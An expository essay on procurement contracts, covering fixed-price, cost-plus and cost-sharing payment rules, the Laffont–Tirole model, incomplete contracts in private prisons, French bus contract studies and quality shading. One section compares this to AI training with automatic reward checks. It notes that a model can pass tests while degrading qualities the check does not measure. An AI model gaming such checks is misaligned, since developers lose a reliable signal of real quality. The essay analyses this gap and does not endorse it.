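# Fixed-Price and Cost-Plus Contracts and the Quality That Contracts Cannot Specify

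## How procurement contracts pay, and what they leave out

A procurement contract sets out what a supplier will deliver and how the buyer will pay for it. Governments sign such contracts for roofs, warships, school meals and the running of whole prisons. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so the supplier keeps every dollar it saves. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the supplier's actual costs and adds a fee, so the supplier gains nothing by saving, and the usual complaint is that this leads to waste. A less obvious problem with fixed-price contracts is that they also reward savings that make the product worse in ways the buyer cares about but did not or could not write into the contract.

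### One job priced three ways

Suppose a contractor agrees to put a new roof on a school. Both sides expect the job to cost $100,000 and regard $10,000 as a fair profit. The contract specifies the roof's area, the thickness of the insulation and a water test on the day of handover.

The contractor can cut the cost by 10 in two ways. It can work harder, by planning better, ordering on time and keeping the crew busy, and deliver the same roof for 90. Or it can lay a cheaper membrane that passes the water test but lasts twelve years instead of twenty. No inspection at handover will catch the difference, and the contract doesn't forbid the cheaper membrane.

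Under a fixed price of 110, either saving raises the contractor's profit from 10 to 20. Under cost-plus with a fee of 10, the profit stays at 10 and the school's bill falls to 100. Under a third contract, halfway between these two, the parties agree on a target cost of 100 and a target profit of 10, and split any overrun or saving equally. If the final cost is 90, the contractor's profit is 15.

| Contract | Profit with no saving | Profit after harder work saves 10 | Profit after a worse membrane saves 10 | School pays after either saving |
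|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 10 | 20 | 20 | 110 |
| Even split | 10 | 15 | 15 | 105 |
| Cost-plus | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The two columns for the savings are identical because the accounts show a cost of 90 in both cases, and a payment that depends only on recorded cost must then be the same.

Harder work and a cheap membrane each save 10, but they affect the school very differently. Harder work harms nobody. The cheap membrane shortens the roof's life by eight years, and if those years are worth 15 to the school, the result is a net loss of 5 however the contract divides it. Under the fixed price, the contractor gains 10 and the school loses 15. Under the even split, the contractor gains 5 and the school loses 10, because it saves 5 on the bill but still loses the 15. Under cost-plus, the contractor has no reason to use the cheap membrane.

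A cost-plus contractor has no reason to work harder either. Careful planning means late evenings and quarrels with suppliers, none of which appears in the accounts. If the contractor counts that trouble as a loss of 4, planning brings a net gain of 6 under the fixed price and 1 under the even split, but a net loss of 4 under cost-plus. Swapping the membrane takes only a phone call, so with these numbers a contractor that keeps some of each saved dollar, but less than 40 cents, gives up the planning and still gains from the cheap membrane. A contractor that has scruples or hopes to win the contract for the next school's roof may decide against the swap, but the payment terms give it no reason to.

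### The payment rule

All three contracts are cases of one formula. Write C for the actual cost, C₀ for the target cost and A for the price the buyer pays if the cost comes in exactly on target. Then:

Payment = A + (1 − s) × (C − C₀)

Supplier's profit = (A − C₀) + s × (C₀ − C)

The supplier bears a share s of each extra dollar of cost, and so keeps the same share of each dollar saved. Economists call s the power of the incentive. At s = 1 the contract is fixed-price, and the buyer pays A whatever the job costs. At s = 0 it is cost-plus, and the buyer pays the actual cost plus a constant fee of A − C₀. At s = ½ the buyer and supplier split overruns and savings evenly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to that year's economics prize, gives the same rule using b for the buyer's share, so s = 1 − b. In 1986, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole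 studied how large s should be when the buyer can see what a job cost but not how little it could have cost.

The United States federal government uses the whole range of these contracts. Under *Subpart 16.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, a firm-fixed-price contract places "maximum risk" on the contractor and gives it the greatest incentive to control costs. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of that rulebook, describes a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract as one whose fee does not change with actual cost. It bans the cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contract because the contractor would earn more by spending more. If the fee is 10 percent of cost, a saving of 10 lowers the contractor's profit by 1, so the power of the incentive is −0.1.

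The even split is also the starting point for a type of defence contract with a target cost and a ceiling price. Under *216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026), contracting officers are to begin with a 50/50 share and a ceiling of 120 percent. For the school roof, the ceiling would be 120, and the payment would reach it when the cost also reached 120. At that point the profit would be zero and the contractor would pay every further dollar itself, so s would jump from ½ to 1.

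The accompanying guidance, *PGI 216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts*, explains that the split is even because the parties are to set a target cost that they think the contractor is as likely to exceed as to undercut. It also warns that the main contract's figures can mislead, because firm-fixed-price subcontracts often make up a large part of the contractor's cost. If they make up half the target cost, a ceiling 20 percent above target gives the contractor closer to 40 percent protection on the costs that can change. The guidance addresses overpaying, but subcontracts matter for quality too. The roofing firm that picks the membrane may be working at s = 1 even when the main contractor is on cost-plus.

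*Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), a White House executive order of April 30, made fixed-price contracts the default for federal agencies. According to the order, agencies committed about $120 billion to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024, and such contracts provide "little incentive to control costs". Agency heads must now approve exceptions in writing if they exceed $100 million at the Department of War or $10 million at most other agencies. Research and the early development of major systems are exempt from that approval.

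The order is right about cost control, since at s = 0 the supplier has no financial reason to save. Its suggestion that cost-reimbursement leads to poorly defined deliverables is weaker. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, officials may use cost-reimbursement only when they cannot define the requirement, or estimate the cost, well enough for a fixed price, so the vagueness is often the reason for the contract type. Setting a fixed price for a vaguely described job raises s to 1 but leaves the description vague, and the supplier is left to work out how little it requires.

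### Observable, verifiable, contractible

The school could have named the membrane in the contract, and this approach works well for many qualities. A defence buyer can tie a contractor's profit to a missile's range or an aircraft's speed, because anyone with the right instruments can measure them. Other qualities are hard to specify in a contract, for reasons that prisons illustrate.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, examined the American Correctional Association's accreditation standards for prisons and a 1990 contract under which the Corrections Corporation of America was to build and run a prison for the government of Nashville, Tennessee. Food was easy to specify. The standards set the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals. An official can count the meals served, and a judge can use that count to decide whether the contractor met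 the standard.

The association had 463 standards for adult prisons, 38 of them mandatory, but most required a written policy on a subject without specifying what it should contain. The mandatory standard on force allowed it only as a last resort, for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes, and required a written report each time. The Nashville contract let guards use non-deadly force to enforce the prison's regulations and orders, which Hart and colleagues call "a weak restriction indeed". The standards required 120 hours of training in an officer's first year but barely covered the quality of the training or the officer.

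Economists call a quality *observable* if the buyer and the supplier can both see it, and *verifiable* if one side can prove it to an outsider such as a court, so that payment can depend on it. A prison guard's judgment is observable, because a warden and a government monitor who spend a year on the same wing will both know which guards calm fights and which start them. It is not verifiable, because a court did not see the fights and has only a report in which the guard's colleagues describe the use of force as a last resort.

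A quality is *contractible* if the parties can write it into an enforceable contract, which requires them to describe it beforehand and later prove whether it was delivered. A judge could easily establish whether a prison had screened new arrivals for some infection, but nobody could have drafted the clause before the infection was known. Noncontractible quality is whatever matters to the buyer but fails either condition, even if both sides can see it clearly.

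Buyers often specify a proxy for quality that a contract can enforce, as the prison standards do with hours of training. A proxy helps only to the extent that it is correlated with quality, and a contractor that wants to save money can fill the 120 hours with cheap training.

*Shading* is lowering noncontractible quality without breaching the contract. A supplier that serves two meals a day when the contract requires three is in breach, but one that hires the least experienced guards the contract permits is shading. In the roof example, laying the cheap membrane is shading because no clause covered it. If the contract had named a membrane, secretly laying a different one would have been a breach, however hard to detect. The distinction matters because better inspectors and tougher courts reduce breaches, but even perfect enforcement of every clause would not prevent shading.

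### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Shading is possible because contracts are *incomplete*, meaning they do not settle what happens in every circumstance. Hart and colleagues attribute this to the number of things that could happen. In their account, the two sides agree on a basic service and a price, then bargain over changes once they know which ones matter.

If they fail to agree, the outcome depends on who holds the *residual control right*, which is economists' term for the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The Nobel committee's popular summary, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), explains that a contract that cannot specify future actions "must instead specify who has the right to decide". That right normally belongs to the owner of the facility, but Hart and colleagues do not require legal title. If the government owns a prison and sells a company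 the right to operate it for some years, the company holds the residual control rights for those years.

Suppose a prison manager finds a way to run the night shift with fewer guards, and the contract sets no minimum. The manager of a private prison can make the change without asking, while the manager of a public one needs the government's agreement. Even a private operator, however, needs the government's consent to be paid extra for a costly improvement. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model of private prisons starts from this difference in who may approve a cost cut.

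Laffont and Tirole assume that a court can verify the supplier's costs, so the buyer can choose any s it likes. Hart and colleagues assume that a court can verify neither quality nor costs, which rules out cost sharing and leaves the buyer to choose who holds control. The first assumption fits federal cost-reimbursement contracts, which agencies may use only with contractors whose accounting systems can separate out the costs of the job. The second fits the Nashville contract, which paid a fixed fee for construction and then a daily rate per prisoner, so nobody had to know what the company had spent.

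### Automatic checks in the training of AI

Developers of AI systems face a similar gap between what they can check and what they want. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. One way to improve it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or running code through unit tests to see whether its output is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, instead of using a score from a separate model trained to predict human preferences. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as calling the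 method the "de facto new major stage" in building language models in 2025. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right in the Right Way* that such a reward specifies what counts as success but not how the model should get there. A repair to a faulty program can pass every test even if it replaces an entire function with code that its programmer no longer recognises. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists helpfulness, safety, tone and style among the things that verifiable rewards do not directly capture. Developers can add rewards for some of these, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes using a second language model to grade answers against a list of criteria, but the training then depends heavily on how good the grader is. How does training hard on what the check measures affect the qualities it leaves out?

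## The Laffont–Tirole model: how much of the cost the supplier should bear

In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) analysed a case in which quality cannot suffer, because every supplier delivers the same product and only the cost varies. They found that most suppliers should bear only part of their costs. A fixed price rewards every saving in full, but a single price has to be high enough for an inefficient supplier, which leaves an efficient one with a large profit at the taxpayer's expense. This objection to fixed prices does not depend on quality, which Laffont and Tirole took up in later work.

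### What the buyer can and cannot see

A government wants a bridge and has one supplier able to build it. The supplier's cost is

C = θ − e

Here θ is the supplier's *cost type*, meaning its cost before any effort to reduce it, and e is the amount by which its manager's effort reduces that cost. A low θ may come from an experienced crew or a nearby quarry, and a high e from careful scheduling and hard bargaining with subcontractors. Effort costs the manager ψ(e), measured in dollars, and each additional dollar of savings is harder to achieve than the last.

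The buyer can read C in the accounts but sees neither θ nor e. A recorded cost of $10 million could come from a supplier with a low θ whose manager made no effort, or from one with a high θ whose manager worked hard. The buyer knows only how common each type is. F(θ) is the probability that the supplier's type is θ or lower, and the density f(θ) measures how likely types near θ are.

If the buyer pays T in total, the manager is left with U = T − C − ψ(e). A buyer who knew θ would ask for the right effort and pay C + ψ(e), leaving U at zero. Any U above zero is *information rent*, the profit a supplier earns because the buyer does not know how low the supplier's costs could be.

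Rent is a transfer from taxpayers to the supplier, but it harms society because the taxes that fund it discourage work and investment. Each dollar of tax costs society 1 + λ dollars, where λ is the *social cost of public funds*. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, cite Laffont's estimate that λ is about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in less developed ones. A dollar of rent therefore costs society a net λ dollars, even if the supplier's owners enjoy the dollar as much as taxpayers would have. Armstrong and Sappington add that the conclusions are much the same if taxes do no damage but the regulator cares less about shareholders than about consumers.

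The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out three conditions that the buyer's offer must meet. Every type must be willing to sign, so U cannot fall below zero for any type (the participation constraint). The buyer cannot see the manager's effort and so cannot order it, which means the payment terms must lead the manager to choose the effort the buyer wants (the effort constraint). No type may gain by posing as another (the self-selection constraint). Everyone in the model is risk-neutral, so an honest error in forecasting the cost does not affect the analysis.

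### Why one fixed price for everyone is expensive

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between $10 million and $11 million, and ψ(e) = e²/2, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Saving one more dollar then causes the manager e dollars' worth of trouble, so more effort is worthwhile until e reaches 1. At that point the manager has cut the cost by $1 million and gone to $0.5 million worth of trouble, a net gain of $0.5 million.

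Under a fixed price, every manager chooses e = 1. The least efficient supplier builds the bridge for 10 and needs another 0.5 to compensate its manager for the effort, so it won't sign for less than 10.5. The most efficient supplier is also paid 10.5, but it builds the bridge for 9 with the same effort, so it keeps a rent of 1. The average rent across supplier types is 0.5.

Under cost-plus with no fee, the buyer pays θ, suppliers earn no rent, and their managers make no effort. The fixed price produces a net saving of half a million dollars per bridge, but the buyer's average payment is 10.5 under both contracts, so in this example the suppliers keep all of that saving.

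In his Nobel lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy*, Tirole (2014) explained that a fixed-price supplier keeps profit due to luck as well as the profit it deserves for its effort, and that the buyer cannot tell the two apart. The buyer cannot solve this by taking the profit back later, because a supplier that expects to lose whatever it saves will stop cutting costs.

Offering a lower price to efficient suppliers alone would not work either, because they would claim to be inefficient. A supplier whose θ is one dollar lower than another's can match the other's recorded cost with one dollar less effort, which spares its manager ψ'(e), the burden of saving the last dollar. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, call this kind of advantage a slack rent, since the supplier takes it as less effort instead of money. To stop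 the supplier from posing as the less efficient one, the buyer has to let it keep an advantage at least this large.

The same reasoning applies to each pair of neighbouring types, so the rents add up. The least efficient supplier earns no rent, and rent grows by ψ'(e) for each dollar that θ falls. A manager who keeps a share s of each dollar saved works until ψ'(e) = s, so rent grows at the rate s, which is 1 under a fixed price and 0 under cost-plus. The buyer can therefore reduce the rent of efficient suppliers by lowering the power of the contracts it offers to inefficient ones.

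### The best compromise

To find the optimal power of the contract meant for type θ, suppose the buyer raises it just enough to obtain one more unit of effort. Each supplier of that type saves a dollar of cost but bears ψ'(e) in additional disutility of effort, for a net gain of 1 − ψ'(e). Since taxpayers would otherwise have covered that amount, society gains (1 + λ)(1 − ψ'(e)), weighted by f(θ), the frequency of the type.

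But the contract for type θ is now more attractive to every supplier with lower costs, and the buyer must pay all of them more to keep them from taking it. Their rent rises by ψ''(e), the rate at which ψ'(e) increases with effort. These suppliers make up a fraction F(θ) of the total, and each dollar of their rent costs society λ. The buyer should stop raising the power when the gain equals the loss:

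(1 + λ) · f(θ) · [1 − ψ'(e)] = λ · F(θ) · ψ''(e)

Dividing both sides by (1 + λ) · f(θ) and rearranging gives the model's main result:

ψ'(e) = 1 − [λ/(1+λ)] · [F(θ)/f(θ)] · ψ''(e)

The left side is also s, the share of cost that the supplier should bear. For the most efficient type, F(θ) is zero because no lower-cost supplier exists that could pose as it, so this type gets s = 1, a fixed price. Every other type bears a smaller share, and the share falls as θ rises, provided that F(θ)/f(θ) rises with θ, as it does for many common distributions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compares this to James Mirrlees's theory of income tax, in which the highest earner should face a marginal rate of zero, while a positive marginal rate on lower earners helps the state collect more from those at the top.

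The subtracted term comes entirely from the cost of leaving rent to the supplier. If λ were zero, the term would be zero and every supplier should have a fixed-price contract. The formula does not include quality, so a buyer can accept this argument for cost sharing without believing that any supplier would skimp on quality.

The buyer can implement the optimum without learning θ by paying A + (1 − s) × (C − C₀) and letting the supplier choose the target cost C₀. The buyer publishes a menu that lists a payment A and a share s for each possible target. Low targets come with a share near 1, which appeals to a supplier that expects lower costs than most others. High targets come with a smaller share, so the buyer covers more of any overrun. For the bridge, with λ = 0.3, the menu includes these three contracts:

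| Cost type θ | Supplier's share s | Target cost C₀ | Payment on target A | Rent | Rent if everyone gets a fixed price of 10.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10.38 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 10.5 | 0.88 | 9.62 | 10.42 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 11.0 | 0.77 | 10.23 | 10.53 | 0 | 0 |

If the most efficient supplier took the contract in the bottom row, it would undercut the target by 1 and keep 0.77 after deducting its manager's effort. Its own contract leaves it 0.88, so it has no reason to choose the other one. At λ = 1, where public money is much more expensive, the supplier's share of the cost falls from 1 for the most efficient type to 0.5 for the least efficient, and the most efficient type's rent drops to 0.75.

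| Policy | Best type's rent | Average rent | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus for everyone | 0 | 0 | 10.50 |
| Fixed price for everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| Best menu, λ = 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 10.43 |
| Best menu, λ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 10.38 |

With these numbers, the best menu is only slightly better than a single fixed price. Counting both taxpayers and suppliers, a fixed price for everyone raises social welfare by 0.5 compared with cost-plus for everyone. The best menu raises it by 0.51 at λ = 0.3 and by 0.58 at λ = 1. The fixed price therefore gives about 98 percent of the best menu's gain in a country with efficient taxes (λ = 0.3) and 86 percent where λ = 1.

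The fixed price does so well here because the buyer's uncertainty is small. Costs differ across suppliers by only 1, and effort can save 1. If the range of θ were wider, the price would still have to cover the highest-cost supplier, so the rents of all the others would grow. A fixed price for everyone becomes worse for society than cost-plus for everyone once the range exceeds about 4.3 at λ = 0.3, or 2 at λ = 1. A fixed price therefore suits a routine job whose cost the buyer can estimate closely, and becomes expensive when estimates vary widely.

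For the same reason, a buyer that can narrow the range should raise the power of its contracts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions that a buyer can narrow it by auctioning the job or by comparing the supplier's costs with those of similar firms. It also concludes from the model that auditors may find a supplier's costs were higher than they needed to be even when the contract was a good one, since the buyer accepted some waste in return for paying less rent.

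### Two contracts instead of a full menu

A menu with a separate contract for every possible cost is difficult for a procurement office to implement, and designing it requires knowing the distribution of types. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation*, asked how much a buyer would lose by offering only two contracts, a fixed price and full reimbursement of costs. He assumed that every cost type in the range is equally likely, that the manager's cost of effort is quadratic (as in the bridge example), and that the buyer minimises its expected payment. Under those assumptions, the two contracts always achieve at least three quarters of the saving that the best possible menu achieves over pure cost reimbursement.

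In the bridge example, a buyer that cares only about its own bill counts each dollar of rent as a full dollar lost, so λ/(1+λ) in the formula becomes 1. In its best full menu, s falls from 1 for the most efficient type to 0 for the least efficient, and the average payment drops from 10.5 to 10.33. If the buyer can offer only two contracts, it should let the supplier choose between a fixed price of 10 and reimbursement. Suppliers with θ below 10.5 take the fixed price, the others choose reimbursement, and the average payment is 10.375. This saves 0.125, three quarters of the 0.167 saved by the full menu. If the range of costs were half as wide, two contracts would achieve 86 percent of the full menu's saving.

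The two-contract menu can do badly when the supplier's possible types are not all equally likely. *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts* (Chu and Sappington, 2007) shows this for the case where high-cost suppliers are more common than low-cost ones. In one of its examples, the range of costs is five times the saving that efficient effort would bring, and about 94 percent of suppliers fall in the upper half of the range. The fixed price and reimbursement together then secure less than 20 percent of the possible gain, because the buyer can get only full effort or none, and a fixed price high enough to attract the many high-cost suppliers greatly overpays the few low-cost ones.

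Chu and Sappington propose keeping the reimbursement contract but replacing the fixed price with a contract that splits costs. This pair of contracts secures more than 80 percent of the gain in the same case, almost 90 percent when all types are equally likely, and at least 73 percent for every distribution they analyse. They established the 73 percent minimum for only one family of distributions and supported it with simulations for another. They see the results as consistent with the wide use of cost sharing in practice.

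Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, showed that Rogerson's pair also minimises the largest expected payment a buyer could face when it does not know how hard the manager finds it to cut costs. Any other scheme that costs the buyer less in some cases costs more in others.

Even a choice between two contracts may be more than a buyer needs. In *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy*, Brown and Sappington (2018) studied electricity distributors that manage small local energy projects. They found that letting the distributor choose among cost-sharing rules typically adds very little to a single well-chosen rule. Some American regulators have offered firms a choice between a price cap and cost reimbursement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that elsewhere ordinary bargaining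 may have the same effect as offering a choice, because a firm that expects low costs will argue for a contract that lets it keep the savings.

### What French bus contracts cost

French cities provide an unusually good test because their transport authorities used only the two contracts that Rogerson considered. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, examined 59 urban networks from 1985 to 1993, giving 531 yearly observations. All the networks served areas of more than 100,000 people, and Paris, Lyon and Marseille were excluded. A single operator ran each network for a local authority, which set the routes, fares and capacity. Under a cost-plus contract, the authority collected the fares and paid the operating costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the operator received a subsidy agreed in advance, kept the fares and paid for any cost overrun.

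Neither θ nor e appears in any city's accounts, so Gagnepain and Ivaldi had to infer them. They focused on labour, which makes up roughly 60 percent of operating costs, and assumed that the number of extra staff a network needs, compared with an ideal one, depends on θ − e. Here θ represents local difficulties such as congestion or conflict with unions, and e represents a manager's effort to train and monitor drivers and settle disputes. The theory implies that a cost-plus manager makes no effort and that a fixed-price manager works until further savings are not worth the effort. Gagnepain and Ivaldi built both implications into a cost equation and estimated the distribution of θ and the cost of effort that best fit the recorded figures.

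A statistical test strongly favoured this equation over a standard one without hidden information. But no one observed the managers' effort directly. Zero effort under cost-plus contracts is an assumption, and the data show only how far costs under fixed-price contracts fall below the level that assumption implies.

In the raw data, average cost was 30 percent higher under fixed-price contracts than under cost-plus, the opposite of the expected result. Gagnepain and Ivaldi attribute this to differences in network size. For a network of average size paying average wages and prices, they estimate an average cost of 3.968 francs under a fixed-price contract and 4.125 francs under cost-plus, which is about 4 percent higher.

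A saving of four percent is modest for a move from s = 0 to s = 1, and some of it may come from savings that passengers would not have welcomed. According to Gagnepain and Ivaldi, operators understand drivers' behaviour towards customers, among other things, better than the authorities do. If an operator saved money by hiring or training drivers less carefully, its recorded costs would fall, and the estimates would count this as better management.

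They then calculated what each city would gain by replacing its contract with an optimal menu. They estimated the λ this required from fares, assuming that each authority had set them to maximise social welfare. λ averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.73. They considered a regulator who knew only the lowest and highest inefficiency among the networks, and one who knew the operator's θ exactly.

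They report results for fourteen cities, seven with each type of contract. In all seven cost-plus cities, even the poorly informed regulator's menu would have improved welfare, by between 0.6 million francs (Cannes) and 24.8 million (Bordeaux). The same menu would have reduced welfare in all seven fixed-price cities, by 11.5 million francs in Lille, for example. Perfect information would have added almost nothing in Lille, Caen, Grenoble or Nantes, but 6.2 million francs in Toulouse.

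So the rents that worried Laffont and Tirole were close to zero in several cities that paid a fixed price. Gagnepain and Ivaldi conjecture that fixed-price contracts require better-informed regulators. An authority that knows roughly what its buses should cost can set a price close to that cost. This fits the bridge example, where the case against a universal fixed price weakened as the range of possible costs narrowed. But an authority that adopts a fixed price without knowing its operator's costs could still pay large rents.

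### Who ends up with which contract

Comparing costs under different contracts can mislead because, in the model, efficient suppliers choose the fixed price when offered a menu, and their costs would have been lower under any contract. American telephone companies under price caps, which work much like fixed prices, charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than companies whose regulators reimbursed costs. The model predicts this pattern, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that the companies under price caps may have been more efficient from the start.

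Gagnepain and Ivaldi argued that French operators had not sorted themselves in this way. Before 1993 authorities renewed contracts automatically, and only 1.1 percent of arrangements switched type during the period. Local history seemed to explain the choice of contract better than efficiency did. Allowing the distribution of θ to differ between the two contract types did not significantly improve the model's fit. That is reassuring, but with 59 networks the test could have missed a real difference.

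Gagnepain and Ivaldi returned to the question in *Contract choice, incentives, and political capture in public transport services* (2009), using data on 49 networks and 136 contracts from 1987 to 2001. By then there had been 20 switches between contract types, 17 of them from cost-plus to fixed-price. They estimated the choice of contract together with its effect on costs, and allowed for authorities that give extra weight to the interests of the operator's workers or owners. They rejected the hypothesis that the two contracts came from an optimal menu, and found that politics explained the choices better. They also found that ignoring how authorities choose contracts leads to an underestimate of the effect on costs, whereas simple self-selection by efficient operators would have led to an overestimate. The true saving may well be larger than the earlier estimates implied.

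A third study of the French contracts, *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort, 2012), is closer to Rogerson. It fits a model in which operators do choose between a fixed price and cost-plus according to their underlying costs. Authorities in the model cannot commit themselves for long, and they raise the fixed-price subsidy at each renegotiation until less efficient operators accept it too. This is hard to reconcile fully with the 2009 result, but the 2009 test concerned a complete optimal menu, whereas the 2012 model allows only two contracts and lets them change over time.

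The 2012 estimates show why operators had lobbied for longer contracts. If authorities could have committed fully from the start, operators' rents would have risen by about €8.2 million and the burden on taxpayers by €8 million.

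## What cost sharing does to quality that cannot be verified

In the bridge example, savings did no harm because the bridge was the same whatever it cost. When a supplier can also save by shading quality, a larger share s rewards shading as well as effort, which gives the buyer another reason to bear part of the cost. Tirole listed this danger first among his caveats about high-powered contracts, and concluded that a buyer who strengthens the incentive must also monitor quality more closely. Monitoring helps most with verifiable qualities. Laffont and Tirole studied what to do about the others in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries* (1991), and returned to the problem in their 1993 book.

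### One instrument for two goals

The earlier theory needs no change if a court can verify quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that good and bad versions of a product then count as different products, and the contract can name the one the buyer wants. If a court cannot verify quality, the effect of cost sharing on quality depends on whether customers learn the quality before purchase, as with a *search good*, or only afterward, as with an *experience good*. The school's roof is an experience good, since the cheap membrane looks as good as the better one on the day of handover. A sofa that customers can try in the shop is a search good, at least for comfort.

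Customers buy an experience good before they know its quality, so current sales reveal nothing about it. The buyer can then base payment only on recorded cost, and must use a single number, s, to influence both how hard the supplier works and how much it shades quality. A higher s increases both. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the more a buyer cares about the quality of an experience good, the lower the power of the contract should be. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny give a similar warning, but they reach it by asking who may approve a cost cut.

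### An illustration

The numbers here are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. As before, effort e saves e and costs the manager e²/2. The supplier can also shade quality by x, which saves 2√x, so each further cut saves less than the one before. Shading harms the buyer by d·x. It also costs the supplier r·x in future business, because some customers eventually notice and go to rivals.

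The supplier keeps a share s of both savings, so it maximises

s·(e + 2√x) − e²/2 − r·x

As in the bridge example, the supplier chooses effort e = s. One more unit of shading brings it s/√x and costs it r, so it stops at x = (s/r)². The surplus for everyone together is

e − e²/2 + 2√x − d·x

The lost business does not appear in the surplus because rivals gain what the supplier loses. The payment does not appear either, because it only moves money between the buyer and the supplier (the example ignores the cost of taxation). With r = 1 and d = 2, the results are:

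| Supplier's share s | Effort e | Shading x | Net gain from effort | Net gain from shading | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost-plus) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1 (fixed price) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ideal, if the buyer could order both | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

A buyer who cared only about effort would set s at 1, and one who cared only about shading would set it at 0.5. The best compromise is 0.6, which is closer to 0.5 because a given error in s reduces the buyer's gain four times as much through shading as through effort. The buyer gives up 0.08 of the possible gain from effort and 0.02 of that from shading. This loss is small compared with the loss under a fixed price, where the supplier shades so much that the harm cancels the entire saving.

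Cost-plus also does badly, partly because the manager makes no effort and partly because the supplier delivers some quality that is worth less than it costs. The ideal amount of shading is 0.25, because the first cuts to quality save more than the buyer loses, but a cost-plus supplier has no reason to make them.

The buyer knows this supplier's cost type, so the supplier earns no information rent. Even so, the buyer should lower s to 0.6, whereas the most efficient supplier in the bridge example got a fixed price. The best share falls further as the harm grows. If d is 4 instead of 2, the best share is one third, and a fixed price produces a surplus of −1.5, which is worse than cost-plus.

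### Suppliers with future business to lose

In the Academy's account of the experience-good result, an impatient manager cares mainly about current pay and so ignores the sales the firm will lose once customers discover the low quality. A patient manager takes those sales into account, and r in the illustration measures this concern for future sales. It is high if customers are likely to notice low quality and can take their business elsewhere, and if the supplier gives weight to later years. For a roofer who retires before the membrane fails, r is close to zero.

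Raising r with d still at 2 changes the best contract considerably:

| Future business lost per unit of shading, r | Best share s | Surplus at the best share | Surplus under a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.74 | −3.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At r = 2, the supplier's loss from shading equals the buyer's, so it weighs each cut as the buyer would, and a fixed price gives the ideal result for both effort and quality. If r rises to 3, the supplier becomes too cautious. It shades by only 0.11 under a fixed price, and the surplus falls to 0.94.

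So a concern for quality does not always justify cost sharing. A buyer may do better with a fixed price if the supplier expects to compete for the buyer's next contract, and the buyer can raise r by checking suppliers' records before awarding that contract. But the lost business may not match the harm. A buyer that needs one roof in twenty years has little future business to withhold, and customers of a monopoly may have nowhere else to go. If customers stopped buying and no rival gained, the lost business would be a loss to society as well, and the best share at r = 1 would fall from 0.60 to 0.43.

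The Academy's account is clear that concern for quality lowers the power of the contract for an experience good. One catalogue entry for the 1991 chapter, *Provision of quality and power of incentive schemes in regulated industries* (2020), has a garbled abstract that seems to give the opposite result. The abstract appears to merge a sentence about quality with one about the discount factor, the weight a firm gives to future profit.

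### Paying for sales

With a search good, customers see the quality before they buy, so high sales are a sign of high quality. The buyer can reward sales and use the cost-sharing rule only to manage costs. A firm that earns a margin on each customer loses money when it drives customers away, even if no court could establish why they left. The Academy concludes that, in this case, concern for quality need not affect the power of the contract.

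It may still do so indirectly. If the buyer wants better quality and therefore also wants more units, a saving of one dollar per unit is worth more because it applies to more units. Effort to cut costs becomes more valuable, which calls for a higher s. If the buyer prefers fewer but better units, the same reasoning calls for a lower s. The result depends on whether quantity and quality are, in the terms of the 1991 abstract, net complements or net substitutes.

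French bus operators on fixed-price contracts kept the fares, so they were rewarded for sales. An operator that hired careless drivers risked losing passengers, so the estimated savings are less likely to have come at passengers' expense. This protects only passengers who can travel some other way.

Rewarding sales can also lead to too much quality. Pflum (2011) modelled a monopolist whose customers respond to quality that the regulator cannot verify. The firm may supply more or less quality than is ideal, even if it cares only about profit, because it can use quality to influence demand. A bridge or a roof has no sales figures to reward, because the government is the only buyer and buys just one.

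### When quality can be measured

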